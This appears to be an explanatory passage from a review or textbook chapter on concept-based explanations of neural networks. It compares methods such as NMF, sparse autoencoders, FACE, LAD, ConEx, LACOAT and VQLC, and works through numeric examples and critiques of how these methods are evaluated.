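The alternatives treat the activations at one point in a layer as a vector $z$, with one number per channel. Each channel is one axis of the vector space, but a concept can lie along any direction. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes the main methods in a common mathematical form.

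The oldest of these alternatives, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), learns a concept direction from examples. The user supplies images with and without a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV fits a linear classifier $\langle w,z\rangle+\beta$ to separate their activations $z$ at one layer. The vector $w$ becomes the direction for "stripes", and the slope of a class score along $w$ shows whether a little more of the concept would raise the score. TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of and collected labelled examples for. It also doesn't divide the prediction among concepts, because a handful of separately learned directions may not capture everything in the layer's activations.

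Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) finds directions without labels. It stacks activation vectors from many images, usually of one class, as the rows of a matrix $A$, and looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$A\approx UW^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the weights of the concepts in one activation vector. The user chooses the number of concepts. Because no entry is negative, two concepts can't cancel each other out in the reconstruction, unlike the atoms of DictXAI. A concept can still count against a class if the classifier gives it a negative weight.

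For example, suppose an invented layer has three channels with activations (3.5, 0.5, 1.5), and the class score weights them by (1, 0, −0.5), which gives 2.75. NMF has found the concepts (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). The best approximation uses weights of 2 and 1:

| Part | Vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × first concept | (2, 0, 2) | 1.00 |
| 1 × second concept | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |
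| Residual | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.75 |

The residual accounts for only 5% of the activation vector's squared length but 27% of the score, because it points in a direction the classifier is sensitive to.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce activation vectors from a few active concepts. In its standard form, it computes

$$v_i=\max(0,\langle w_i,z\rangle+\beta_i),\qquad \hat z=\sum_i v_i u_i+\beta_D$$

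Here $v_i$ is the weight of concept $i$, $u_i$ is its direction, and $\hat z$ is the reconstruction. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and large weights, so most weights are zero for any one input. Sparse autoencoders often have many more concepts than the layer has channels, so a channel with several meanings may separate into several concepts. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee this separation. Kůr and colleagues cite the SAEBench benchmark, in which better scores on the usual proxy measures did not necessarily bring better results in practical tests. Showing that a model uses a given concept also requires causal tests.

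All these methods produce a discrete list of concepts, but most leave the amount of each concept continuous:

| Method | Discrete part | Continuous part |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | The channel's index | Its relevance |
| Concept direction | The concept's label | The position along the direction |
| NMF | The concept's index | Its non-negative weight |
| Sparse autoencoder | The indices of the active concepts | Their weights |
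| k-means clustering | The index of the nearest cluster centre | Nothing, since the weight is always 1 |

Only k-means, which the early method ACE applied to image segments, assigns each item to exactly one cluster. TCAV's classifier can also produce a yes-or-no label, but its cut-off discards the image's distance from the boundary. An explanation such as "fur, 0.4" therefore draws on a discrete set of concepts but gives each one a continuous amount.

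### Tying the factors to the prediction

Ordinary NMF has no information about the classifier, so it treats a reconstruction error that changes the prediction the same as a harmless one of equal size. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of these errors on images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly. It replaced the activations with reconstructions by CRAFT, an earlier NMF method, and ran the rest of the network. For images of trains, only 40% of the predictions were still correct.

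FACE adds the change in prediction to the quantity that the factorisation minimises:

$$\tfrac12\big\|A-UW^{\top}\big\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(A)\,\|\,p(UW^{\top})\big)$$

Here, $p$ denotes the class probabilities that the network computes from the activations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the second set of probabilities departs from the first, and $\lambda$ determines how much this departure counts.

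Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE with 25 concepts per class on ten ImageNet classes, five classes from the photograph collection COCO and four attributes of celebrity portraits. For the concept insertion test, they started with a blank internal representation and added the most important concepts first. For deletion, they removed the most important concepts first and measured the area above the accuracy curve, so in this version a higher deletion score is better. The ImageNet results for ResNet-34 were as follows:

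| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

FACE reconstructs the activations least accurately but preserves the predictions best. ICE, another NMF method, does the reverse. This supports Bhusal and colleagues' main argument that a close reconstruction can still misrepresent the model.

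The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the deletion scores suggest. Pinsker's inequality limits the total change in the class probabilities to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At FACE's divergence of 0.220, up to 33 percentage points of probability could still move from one class to another, compared with 35 for CRAFT. The gap is wider on the smaller network MobileNetV2, at 33 points for FACE and 45 for CRAFT. The insertion test also overlaps with what FACE optimises, because the test's final step uses the full reconstruction, whose predictions FACE has learned to preserve.

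The setting $\lambda$ needs tuning for each dataset. Bhusal and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ for ImageNet and COCO and $10^{5}$ for the portraits. They didn't test whether people understand the concepts, and some are unexpected. For people with grey hair, CRAFT's leading concept covered the hair, while FACE's covered facial features. The network may well rely on the face, but a reader who sees only the image patches has to work out which aspect of the face matters.

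### Concepts with names

FACE numbers its concepts and leaves people to name them. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the order with a method called language-anchored decomposition (LAD):

1. A language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for cats.
2. A program draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on a training image. CLIP measures how well each circled image matches each description, which gives a rough map for every phrase.
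3. These maps take the place of the weights $U$ in the factorisation. The program keeps them fixed and learns only the directions $W$, so each direction has a name from the start.
4. For a new image, the program keeps $W$ fixed and estimates the weights from the classifier's own activations, without using CLIP.

The comparison with FACE covers many more classes than the original FACE experiments:

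| Images | Insertion, LAD | Insertion, FACE | Deletion, LAD | Deletion, FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 500 classes | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.902 | 0.939 |
| Places365, 364 kinds of scene | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.919 |
| Retinas, four diseases | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.863 |

On natural images and scenes, LAD restores the prediction slightly better, but removing FACE's concepts weakens the prediction more than removing LAD's. On the retinal photographs, removing LAD's concepts has the larger effect, perhaps because signs of disease occupy small regions that match the medical terms.

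When Akash and colleagues let the program learn the weights instead of taking them from CLIP, the ImageNet deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. The language maps therefore strongly influence which directions the method finds. But the insertion and deletion scores don't test whether the names are right, since swapping the labels "green eyes" and "whiskers" after fitting would leave both scores unchanged. The best evidence for the names is visual. The concept "maple neck" consistently appears on the guitar's neck across pictures, while FACE's leading factor moves between parts of the instrument.

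A vocabulary chosen in advance can also hide shortcuts. A language model asked to describe a carton is unlikely to produce the phrase "grey Chinese watermark", the shortcut that Dreyer and colleagues found. LAD would then spread the watermark's effect over phrases about cardboard or leave it in the residual.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan et al., 2026) combines named concept directions with LRP. A language model again proposes descriptions, and a segmentation program looks for matching regions in photographs. ConEx discards concepts that appear in fewer than 15% of a class's images or cover too little of the object. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, this left 348 concepts. Each concept's direction is the average activation of 100 segments that show it minus the average of 100 segments that show other concepts.

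To explain an image, ConEx averages the direction over locations, which leaves one number $v_{k,h}$ for concept $k$ and channel $h$. It uses these numbers to compute a map $M_k$ of where the concept is present, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then multiplies the map by the LRP relevance $S_h$ of the matching channels:

$$C_k=M_k\cdot\sum_h\max(v_{k,h},0)\,S_h$$

A location therefore scores highly only if the concept is present there and the channels associated with the concept matter to the prediction. ConEx then blanks out the concept's region in the image and records the relative fall in the class probability as $w_k$. The final heatmap is the sum of $w_k C_k$ over all the concepts of the class.

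On CUB, this heatmap did better than eight other methods on the pixel-based insertion and deletion tests. The runner-up in every case was Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), and for these tests a lower deletion score is better:

| Network | Insertion, ConEx | Insertion, IIA | Deletion, ConEx | Deletion, IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.47 | 58.13 | 8.19 | 9.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 59.62 | 58.81 | 8.03 | 8.96 |
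| ConvNeXt | 59.12 | 58.48 | 8.25 | 9.68 |

The advantage is small but consistent, and most of it seems to come from the concept maps and their weights rather than from LRP. On ImageNet, when Elisha and colleagues replaced LRP with Grad-CAM, the combined method scored 58.68 on insertion and 8.92 on deletion, compared with 54.92 and 12.68 for Grad-CAM alone. But $w_k$ is itself a small deletion test, since it measures what happens when a region is removed, and this gives the method a built-in advantage on tests of the same kind.

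The tests also score the combined heatmap, which no longer includes the names. A benchmark of computer-generated birds comes closer to testing the concepts, because its software can draw a bird without its beak or tail, which makes it possible to measure how much each part matters. Using the benchmark's own list of parts, ConEx scored 0.64 for highlighting only important parts and 0.78 for covering all of them. The best of the five other methods scored 0.61 and 0.76.

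ConEx's concept scores do not add up to the prediction. If the regions for "yellow beak" and "striped head" overlap, blanking one also removes part of the other, so both scores include the effect of the shared area.

### How much of the prediction the concepts cover

Kůr and colleagues distinguish two meanings of completeness. A concept set has model completeness if its weights contain enough information to recover the model's output. Attribution completeness applies conservation to concepts, requiring their contributions plus a constant baseline to add up to that output.

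To measure model completeness, they split the model at one layer into $f(x)=g(h(x))$, where $h$ produces the activations and $g$ does the rest. An encoder converts the activations into concept weights, and a decoder turns the weights back into approximate activations. This leads to three errors, which they measure as root mean squares over a dataset. The reconstruction error compares the activations with their approximation. The fidelity error compares the model's output with the output that $g$ produces from the approximation. The incompleteness is the error that remains with the best possible function for predicting the output from the weights. They prove that

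$$\text{incompleteness}\le\text{fidelity error}\le L\times\text{reconstruction error}$$

Here $L$ is the largest factor by which $g$ can magnify a change in its input. The first step holds because the decoder followed by $g$ is one of the functions that could predict the output. In the three-channel example, $L$ is the length of the weight vector (1, 0, −0.5), or 1.12, and the residual has length 0.87, so the bound is 0.97. The actual error is 0.75.

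Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 with NMF, k-means, sparse autoencoders and two other methods, using 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer, and about a tenth earlier in the network, after the last block of convolutions. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that have little effect on the classifier's output, so the invented example is an unusually bad case. When they trained new functions to predict the output from the concept weights, the error fell by at most about 9%. This suggests that the weights lacked the missing information, rather than that it was lost in decoding.

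Completeness alone is easy to achieve, since a single "concept" whose weight equals the class score would recover that score perfectly without explaining it. Kůr and colleagues note that their guarantees do not cover whether a concept has a meaning that people can recognise.

Whether concept attributions add up to the model's output depends on the computation that follows the concepts. If the decoder and the rest of the model are linear, removing a concept, inserting it alone, or multiplying its weight by the gradient gives the same contribution. These contributions add up to the output for the approximate activations, and any difference from the real output is fidelity error. With a nonlinear decoder, the three rules can disagree. In one test with 50 concepts, the summed contributions differed from the total by an average of 3.49 for insertion, 4.20 for removal, and 0.06 for the gradient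 rule. These results apply to the raw class scores, because converting scores to probabilities is nonlinear.

With CRP, the residual consists of the channels that the user doesn't look at, and their contribution is known exactly. NMF and sparse autoencoders leave the residual out of the reconstruction. FACE allows a larger residual but pushes it towards directions that matter less to the prediction. Networks such as FaCT, which have concepts built into their computation, are designed to avoid a residual altogether.

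Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, represent the residual separately, as DictXAI does with its residual atom. Their method, HU-MCD, groups image segments and describes each group by several directions in the activation space. A final group contains every direction perpendicular to the others. The contributions of all groups, including this one, add up exactly to the class score, but only at a layer followed solely by linear operations, which rules out most of the network. In the paper's illustrative example, the named groups have a completeness of 0.66, and the four strongest account for 0.17, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.05. The remaining third belongs to the perpendicular group. Grobrügge and colleagues exclude segments that match this group from their insertion and deletion tests, assuming they have little conceptual meaning, but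 a residual of that size could include a shortcut.

### Few concepts or many

An explanation with a small residual often needs more concepts than a person can take in. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) calculated that CRP produces about 8,000 maps for one image on a ResNet-34. They used NMF to combine the maps of the 300 most relevant channels into ten. They also outlined, in 300 photographs, features that a birdwatching guide lists for five species, such as white wing stripes, and compared the maps with these features.

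The 300 original maps contained the best matches on average, and the ten combined maps came second. The ten most relevant channels did much worse because many of them highlighted the same feature. Combining maps therefore preserved more variety than keeping only the top ten channels. The measure favours large sets because it takes the best match for each feature, and it tests plausibility by checking agreement with birdwatchers. For most species, the match improved up to 25 combined maps and then declined.

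Combining channels can hide differences between them. A single map for the button channels, for example, wouldn't show that round buttons and keyboard keys affect the prediction in opposite directions. Kondapaneni and colleagues also combine channels from different layers, so their maps can't be read as shares of the prediction.

For LAD, Akash and colleagues varied the number of concepts per class:

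| Concepts | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 0.956 |

Doubling the number of concepts from 50 to 100 adds almost nothing. Bhusal and colleagues found that FACE's gains levelled off earlier, at about 25. These figures are for a single class, so a vocabulary for all 1,000 ImageNet classes could still run to thousands of entries, and ConEx uses 3,602.

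People's impressions are a poor guide to the right number. In the black-border study, participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods, although they gave the most correct answers with it. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident and did the worst. Distinct concepts may matter more than a short list. Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts from the same class. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, the method that HU-MCD extends. Many of MCD's concepts were recognisable one at a time but too similar to tell apart. In a similar study by Elisha and colleagues, 58 people scored 72% with ConEx and 58% with ACE. ACE's higher score here shows that results for the same method can differ considerably between studies.

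A program can display fewer concepts than it computes. It can fit 50, show the five with the largest contributions, and combine the rest into a single figure. In the three-channel example, the display would include "unexplained: 0.75 of 2.75", so the reader can see that more than a quarter of the score is not attributed to any named concept.

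## Assigning important tokens to a learned set of concepts

A reader given five concepts and a remainder still has to weigh several amounts. Hard assignment simplifies the explanation by assigning each important token to exactly one concept from a fixed list. The explanation of "thin" is then a single concept, such as "words for weak storytelling", with no number.

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, introduced a method of this kind called Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT). It looks for a word's meaning, which the score leaves out, in the word's vector. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "trump" the verb and "Trump" the name tend to have different vectors. LACOAT has four modules:

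1. The first finds the concepts. It runs the model on the training texts and collects the vector of each word at one layer, skipping words that occur fewer than five times and keeping at most 20 occurrences of each of the others. It then merges similar vectors step by step until 400 or 600 clusters remain, depending on the task. Each cluster is a concept.
2. The second selects tokens. It scores the tokens of a new text with Integrated Gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones until they hold half of the total attribution.
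3. The third maps each selected token to a concept. A linear classifier, trained on the clustered vectors, predicts which cluster the token's vector belongs to.
4. The fourth passes the result to a language model, which puts it into words.

In the invented review, "shines" accounts for 47% of the total magnitude, so the second module would also select "thin". The third module might then place "thin" in a cluster with "flimsy" and "underwritten" rather than one with "slim" and "lightweight".

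Attribution selects the token because it contributed to the prediction, whereas the cluster shows which training vectors resemble the token's vector. The third module could assign a cluster to "the" just as easily. Neither step tests whether the prediction depended on what the members of the cluster have in common. If "thin" were assigned to a cluster of short adjectives, the model might still be using only the word's negative tone.

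### Concepts at different layers

The concepts change from layer to layer. For one negative review, Yu and colleagues identified the most important token at different layers of RoBERTa, a 12-layer language model they had trained to classify sentiment. Before the first layer, the token's cluster contained comparative and superlative adjectives, both positive and negative. At layer 6, the cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs. At layer 12, the most important token was the classification token, a marker that the model adds to every text and uses to make its prediction. Its cluster contained the classification tokens of other reviews, so LACOAT displayed five of those reviews instead of a list of words.

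The last-layer clusters closely match the predictions. In 95% of RoBERTa's clusters, more than 90% of the members came from reviews of a single class, and the most important token belonged to a cluster of the predicted class over 99% of the time. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that attribution selects the right token. But because the clusters match the predictions so closely, the concept may add little to the prediction, showing only that a positive review resembles other positive reviews.

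The third module also makes the most mistakes at the last layer. On held-out tokens from BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, it chose the right sentiment cluster every time at layer 2 but only 68% of the time at layer 12. The right cluster was among its top two choices 83% of the time and among its top five 94%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to the clusters lying close together in the last layer. An explanation that shows only the first choice leaves out how close the second one was.

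Four people judged LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions. They found the concept relevant in 48 cases and helpful for understanding the prediction in 44. They also rated LACOAT at least as useful as both Integrated Gradients and another concept-based method in 89% of comparisons. These ratings measure plausibility, and a cluster of similar reviews with the same label is likely to look relevant even if it doesn't show why the model chose that label.

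### Learning a codebook

LACOAT's clustering compares every vector with every other, so doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the memory it needs. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) avoids these comparisons with vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook. The method, VQLC, learns 400 entries, called codes, by training a small network on the language model's vectors and leaves the language model unchanged.

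The small network starts with an encoder, which slightly adjusts each vector $h$ from the language model:

$$z=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(Wh+b)$$

The network learns $W$, $b$ and $\alpha$, and LN brings the adjusted numbers to a common scale. Since $\alpha$ must stay below 0.5, the original vector always has the larger weight. VQLC then compares the directions of $z$ and each code $v_j$ using the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones:

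$$D(z,v_j)=1-\frac{z\cdot v_j}{\|z\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

After training, the token gets the code with the smallest distance. A decoder tries to reconstruct the encoder's output from the codes of the whole text. With $\hat z$ for the reconstruction and $v$ for the assigned code, training minimises

$$\|z-\hat z\|^2+\beta\,\|z-\mathrm{sg}(v)\|^2$$

The first term makes the codes preserve information. The second, called the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards its code. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds the code fixed in this term, so the term updates only the encoder. VQLC sets $\beta$ to 0.25.

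The codes themselves follow a running average of the vectors assigned to them. If $c_j$ vectors with sum $s_j$ go to code $j$ in the current batch, then

$$n_j\leftarrow\lambda n_j+(1-\lambda)c_j,\qquad m_j\leftarrow\lambda m_j+(1-\lambda)s_j,\qquad v_j=\frac{m_j}{n_j}$$

For example, suppose a code at (1, 0) has a running count $n_j$ of 1 and receives one vector, (0.6, 0.5), from the batch. With $\lambda=0.9$, the code moves to (0.96, 0.05). VQLC uses $\lambda=0.999$, which makes each step a hundred times smaller.

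A code that receives no vectors never moves, because $n_j$ and $m_j$ shrink by the same factor. It can therefore stay unused throughout training while a few well-placed codes receive all the vectors. When the codes started at random positions, RoBERTa's vectors for a set of news articles used only 20 of the 400 codes. VQLC therefore takes its starting positions from K-Means clustering, which raised the number in use to 332. Use was still uneven, with a perplexity of only 96, which is the number of equally used codes that would give the same spread.

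VQLC also encourages variety during training by sampling from the five nearest codes with probability proportional to $\exp(-D/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the sampling favours closer codes.

After training, all tokens with the same code form a concept. VQLC displays each concept as a cloud of its most frequent words or, if classification tokens dominate, as five example texts. In the RoBERTa news model, one concept contained baseball terms and another contained "NASA", "Space" and "Mars".

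### Small shifts across a boundary

Suppose a codebook has only two codes, (1, 0) for "praise for the acting" and (0, 1) for "praise for the photography". The nearest-code rule gives the following results:

| Vector | Distance to (1, 0) | Distance to (0, 1) | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.23 | 0.36 | Acting |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.36 | 0.23 | Photography |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.89 | Acting |

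Hard assignment exaggerates small differences across a boundary and hides larger ones on the same side of it. The first two vectors are only 0.14 apart in a straight line, but they get different concepts. If the model's output is the sum of the two numbers in each vector, it is 1.1 for both, so the explanation changes completely while the output stays the same. The first and third vectors are 0.5 apart, but they get the same explanation.

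The gap between the two distances shows how secure an assignment is. It is 0.13 for the first vector and 0.88 for the third. When the gap is small, an explanation could include the second concept as well, but it would then no longer be a single entry.

During training, at the temperature of 1 that Yu and colleagues use, VQLC's random choice would send a close call like (0.6, 0.5) to the first code 53% of the time and to the second 47%. After training, the same vector always gets the first code, and the explanation doesn't show that the choice was close. The boundaries can also move between training runs, because K-Means gives different starting positions for different random seeds.

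A change of concept can be appropriate. In one LACOAT example, BERT wrongly labelled a negative review as positive. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" corrected the prediction, and the concept changed from a mixture of opinions to clearly negative ones. The explanation should change in this case because the prediction did. A test of instability would use rewordings that leave the prediction unchanged and count how often the concept still changes.

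### VQLC, K-Means and LACOAT compared

The main experiments use the last layer, where VQLC always explains the decision token, the one from which the model makes its prediction. This is the classification token in RoBERTa and BERT, and the final token in LLaMA and Qwen, two larger models that generate text. VQLC uses attribution, specifically Integrated Gradients, to choose a token only when it explains an earlier layer. The introduction to the February 2026 version nevertheless describes the method as explaining important input tokens.

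One advantage of explaining the decision token is that its vector directly determines the prediction. But the explanation no longer shows where in the text the evidence was. For an article about an Olympic swimming relay, the VQLC concept included "freestyle", "Michael" and "Thorpe". This concept describes the kind of article the model recognised, but not which words in the article led to the prediction.

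To compare the three methods, Yu and colleagues removed the direction of the assigned concept, $v$, from the decision token's vector:

$$h'=h-\frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

They then measured how much this reduced the accuracy of a probe, a separate linear classifier that they had trained on the unaltered vectors. A larger fall suggests that the concept matters more. The reported falls, in per cent, were as follows:

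| Texts | Model | LACOAT | K-Means | VQLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | RoBERTa | 37.1 | 38.9 | 39.2 |
| Toxic comments | BERT | 15.8 | 37.4 | 66.8 |
| Toxic comments | LLaMA | 15.4 | 24.5 | 7.6 |
| Toxic comments | Qwen | 24.4 | 26.5 | 48.9 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 41.4 | 44.3 | 48.2 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 39.8 | 40.4 | 21.1 |
| Film reviews | LLaMA | 12.0 | 27.4 | 17.8 |
| Film reviews | Qwen | 37.2 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
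| News | RoBERTa | 66.6 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| News | BERT | 74.8 | 75.1 | 48.9 |
| News | LLaMA | −7.8 | 10.6 | 5.7 |
| News | Qwen | 48.9 | 50.0 | 46.1 |

VQLC ranks first in five of the twelve settings and last in five others. K-Means ranks first in the remaining seven and is never last. VQLC leads by small margins on all three RoBERTa tasks and trails K-Means on all three LLaMA tasks. Its BERT results range from a large win on toxic comments to a large loss on news.

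Even these results may overstate VQLC's performance. For both K-Means and VQLC, the table gives the best of three runs, which favours a method with more variable results. In a separate test of VQLC's standard design, the fall for LLaMA on film reviews was 8.2% instead of 17.8%. The results depend heavily on the settings. For RoBERTa on news, increasing the codebook from 400 to 500 codes shrank the fall from 67.9% to 7.0%, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 shrank it to 4.8%. The standard settings gave the best or nearly the best result for this model and dataset, so VQLC's lead of about one point there is weak evidence.

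Yu and colleagues also asked three language models to rank the concepts by how well they supported the prediction, using 50 examples per dataset. VQLC ranked ahead of K-Means in 10 of the 12 settings and was the best method in all four film-review settings. LACOAT was best in seven settings, including all four news settings. Yu and colleagues told the models to put lists of only common function words or punctuation last, so the rankings mainly reflect how readable and relevant the words are.

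VQLC's clearest advantage over LACOAT is lower memory use. LACOAT used about 300 GB for 200,000 tokens and ran out of the available 512 GB before reaching 300,000. VQLC needed about 50 GB for 300,000. K-Means also avoids comparing every pair of tokens, so it is a simpler alternative for users who only need to process more text than LACOAT can handle.

### Codes that connect two layers

A language model's layers repeat much of the same information, because each layer adds its result to a running vector instead of replacing it. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents CLVQ-VAE, a method designed to find concepts that matter later in the computation. Like VQLC, it has an encoder, a codebook of 400 codes and a decoder. But it assigns codes to vectors from one layer, such as layer 8 of RoBERTa, and its decoder learns to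 reconstruct the vectors of a higher layer, such as layer 12.

The decoder also receives the encoder's original output, so it doesn't have to rely on the codes alone. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the codes contain the important information. When Garg and colleagues removed this bypass, the codes' directions became more similar to each other in eight of nine settings. The bypass seems to help the method learn distinct concepts, but it makes the reconstruction error harder to interpret.

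The code assigned to a word depends on its context as well as on the word itself. In negative film reviews, "entertainment" was usually assigned to a code with 91% of its tokens from negative reviews. In positive reviews, it was usually assigned to a different code, with 97% of its tokens from positive reviews. Garg and colleagues found that about three quarters of the content words they analysed in the RoBERTa film-review model changed their main code between negative and positive reviews.

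For the removal test, they found the most important token with Integrated Gradients, looked up its code and removed that direction from the vector of the whole text. This was the classification token's vector for RoBERTa and BERT, and the average of all token vectors for LLaMA and Qwen. They also removed the directions of other codes in use, as well as random directions. The table shows the accuracy of a small neural probe in per cent:

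| Model and texts | Unaltered | Assigned code removed | Another code removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8 | 5.9 | 62.0 | 81.9 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 91.2 | 61.3 | 88.9 | 91.2 |
| RoBERTa, news | 72.8 | 9.9 | 28.6 | 68.8 |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5 | 53.1 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
| BERT, toxic comments | 90.0 | 73.7 | 86.1 | 90.0 |
| BERT, news | 74.6 | 64.9 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
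| Qwen, film reviews | 87.3 | 61.1 | 70.6 | 87.5 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 83.1 | 58.1 | 65.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen, news | 88.8 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 88.8 |

Garg and colleagues highlight a drop in accuracy of up to 93%. This is the relative drop in the table's first row, from 87.8% to 5.9%, and is far from typical. For LLaMA, which the table leaves out, the relative drops were 13.3%, 5.9% and 1.6%. An earlier version of the paper compared methods in four settings, and CLVQ-VAE caused the lowest accuracy in three. The current version covers twelve settings. CLVQ-VAE causes the lowest accuracy in five of them, and LACOAT's clustering does in three.

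The probe's 5.9% accuracy shows that the removal pushed the vectors to the wrong side of the probe's boundary without erasing the information about sentiment. The film reviews fall into two classes, so a probe with no information about sentiment would be right about half the time. This probe still separates the classes well but swaps their labels, and reversing its answers would make it right 94% of the time.

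The human study tested whether people could interpret the concepts. Without seeing the reviews themselves, fourteen people looked at word clouds for 19 film reviews and guessed the label the model had given each one. They were right in 78% of 266 judgements with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering, while random guessing would give about 50%. They also agreed with each other more and were more confident with CLVQ-VAE. About half of the model's labels were wrong, so people couldn't succeed just by working out each review's true sentiment.

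This is good evidence that the word clouds reveal the model's answer, at least for these reviews. But all 14 people judged the same 19 reviews, so the difference amounts to about five of them. Participants were also asked only for the label, not the reason for it. A cloud of positive words can be enough to guess "positive" without showing what in the review led the model to that answer.

The result was less clear when four language models rated the concepts from 1 to 3 across several models and datasets. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89 and clustering 1.68, both below 2, which the instructions defined as "fair".

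### What removing a direction can show

An explanation based on codes is correct only if a direction in the model's internal space matters to the prediction and the listed words describe that direction. Removal tests only the first condition, as it does for LAD's named concepts.

The K-Means results show that removing a concept can greatly lower accuracy even when its list of tokens isn't meaningful. For the article about the swimming relay, the K-Means concept consisted mostly of punctuation and function words. But on the same news task with RoBERTa, removing K-Means directions lowered accuracy by 66.8%, almost as much as removing VQLC's. Yu and colleagues suggest that K-Means places its centres in dense regions of the space, where removing a direction changes the vectors a great deal even if the direction doesn't correspond to anything meaningful. A large drop in accuracy therefore can't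 confirm that a sensible-looking list is correct.

Removal can also exaggerate the first claim. VQLC picks the code closest in direction to the encoder's version of the decision token's vector, and the test then removes that code's direction from the original vector. The encoder only partly changes the vector, so this usually deletes more of it than removing most other codes would, and it would delete the whole vector if the vector and the code pointed exactly the same way.

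A similar problem affects LACOAT's test. Yu and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the most important cluster from the classification token's vector, which changed 44% of RoBERTa's sentiment predictions. Subtracting random vectors of the same length changed only 0.14%. But if the cluster's average is close to the classification token's vector, the subtraction leaves little for the model to classify. A model that then gave every review the same label would also change about half of its predictions. The random vectors don't rule this out, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are almost always nearly perpendicular to the original vector, so subtracting them removes almost none of it. On a task that requires comparing two sentences, subtracting the cluster's average changed only 8.8% of predictions.

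Removing other codes, as Garg and colleagues did, is a better control because those codes also come from real vectors. Removing the assigned code had the larger effect in eight of nine settings, all except Qwen on news, and this supports the claim that the assigned code is particularly important to the text. But in RoBERTa's news model, removing a different code already cut accuracy from 72.8% to 28.6%. The codes in that model had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction, so removing one also removed much of the others. They are therefore less independent than the term "separate concepts" implies.

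Testing the second claim requires new inputs for which the description and its alternatives predict different outputs. In one of Garg and colleagues' examples, the model misclassified a positive review as negative, even though the review praised an actor's "decent imitation" of Marlon Brando. The word cloud included "imitation", "parody", "fake" and "ripped", and the researchers concluded that the model associates imitation with negative reviews. If so, replacing "imitation" with a neutral word such as "portrayal" should make the output more positive, and adding praise for an impersonation to other reviews should make their outputs more negative. If neither happens, the code may still affect the output, but "imitation" is the wrong name for it.

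Even a correct list of words can leave out what distinguishes a code. For example, "entertainment" belongs to both a mostly positive and a mostly negative code, so seeing it in a word cloud doesn't show which code the model used. The rest of the review distinguishes the two, but the cloud doesn't display it.

### One code or several features

Sparse autoencoders describe a vector by several weighted features, which avoids the sudden switch at a boundary. If the acting feature has direction (1, 0) and the photography feature has direction (0, 1), the vector (0.6, 0.5) gets weights of 0.6 for acting and 0.5 for photography. After the small shift to (0.5, 0.6), the weights are 0.5 and 0.6. Both kinds of praise appear in the explanation before and after the shift, so the reader can see that little has changed. The sudden switch returns if the display shows only the strongest feature.

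Hard assignment also leaves a larger residual. Even with the best weight, 0.6, the acting code reproduces only (0.6, 0) and misses (0, 0.5), which accounts for 41% of the vector's squared length. More generally, the index of one code out of 400 carries at most $\log_2 400$, or about 8.6, bits, while the vector it stands for contains hundreds or thousands of numbers.

In return, the user has only 400 codes to inspect, compared with 24,576 features in each of the sparse autoencoders that Garg and colleagues trained for BERT and RoBERTa. Someone could read through all 400 in a day or two and note which ones look like shortcuts.

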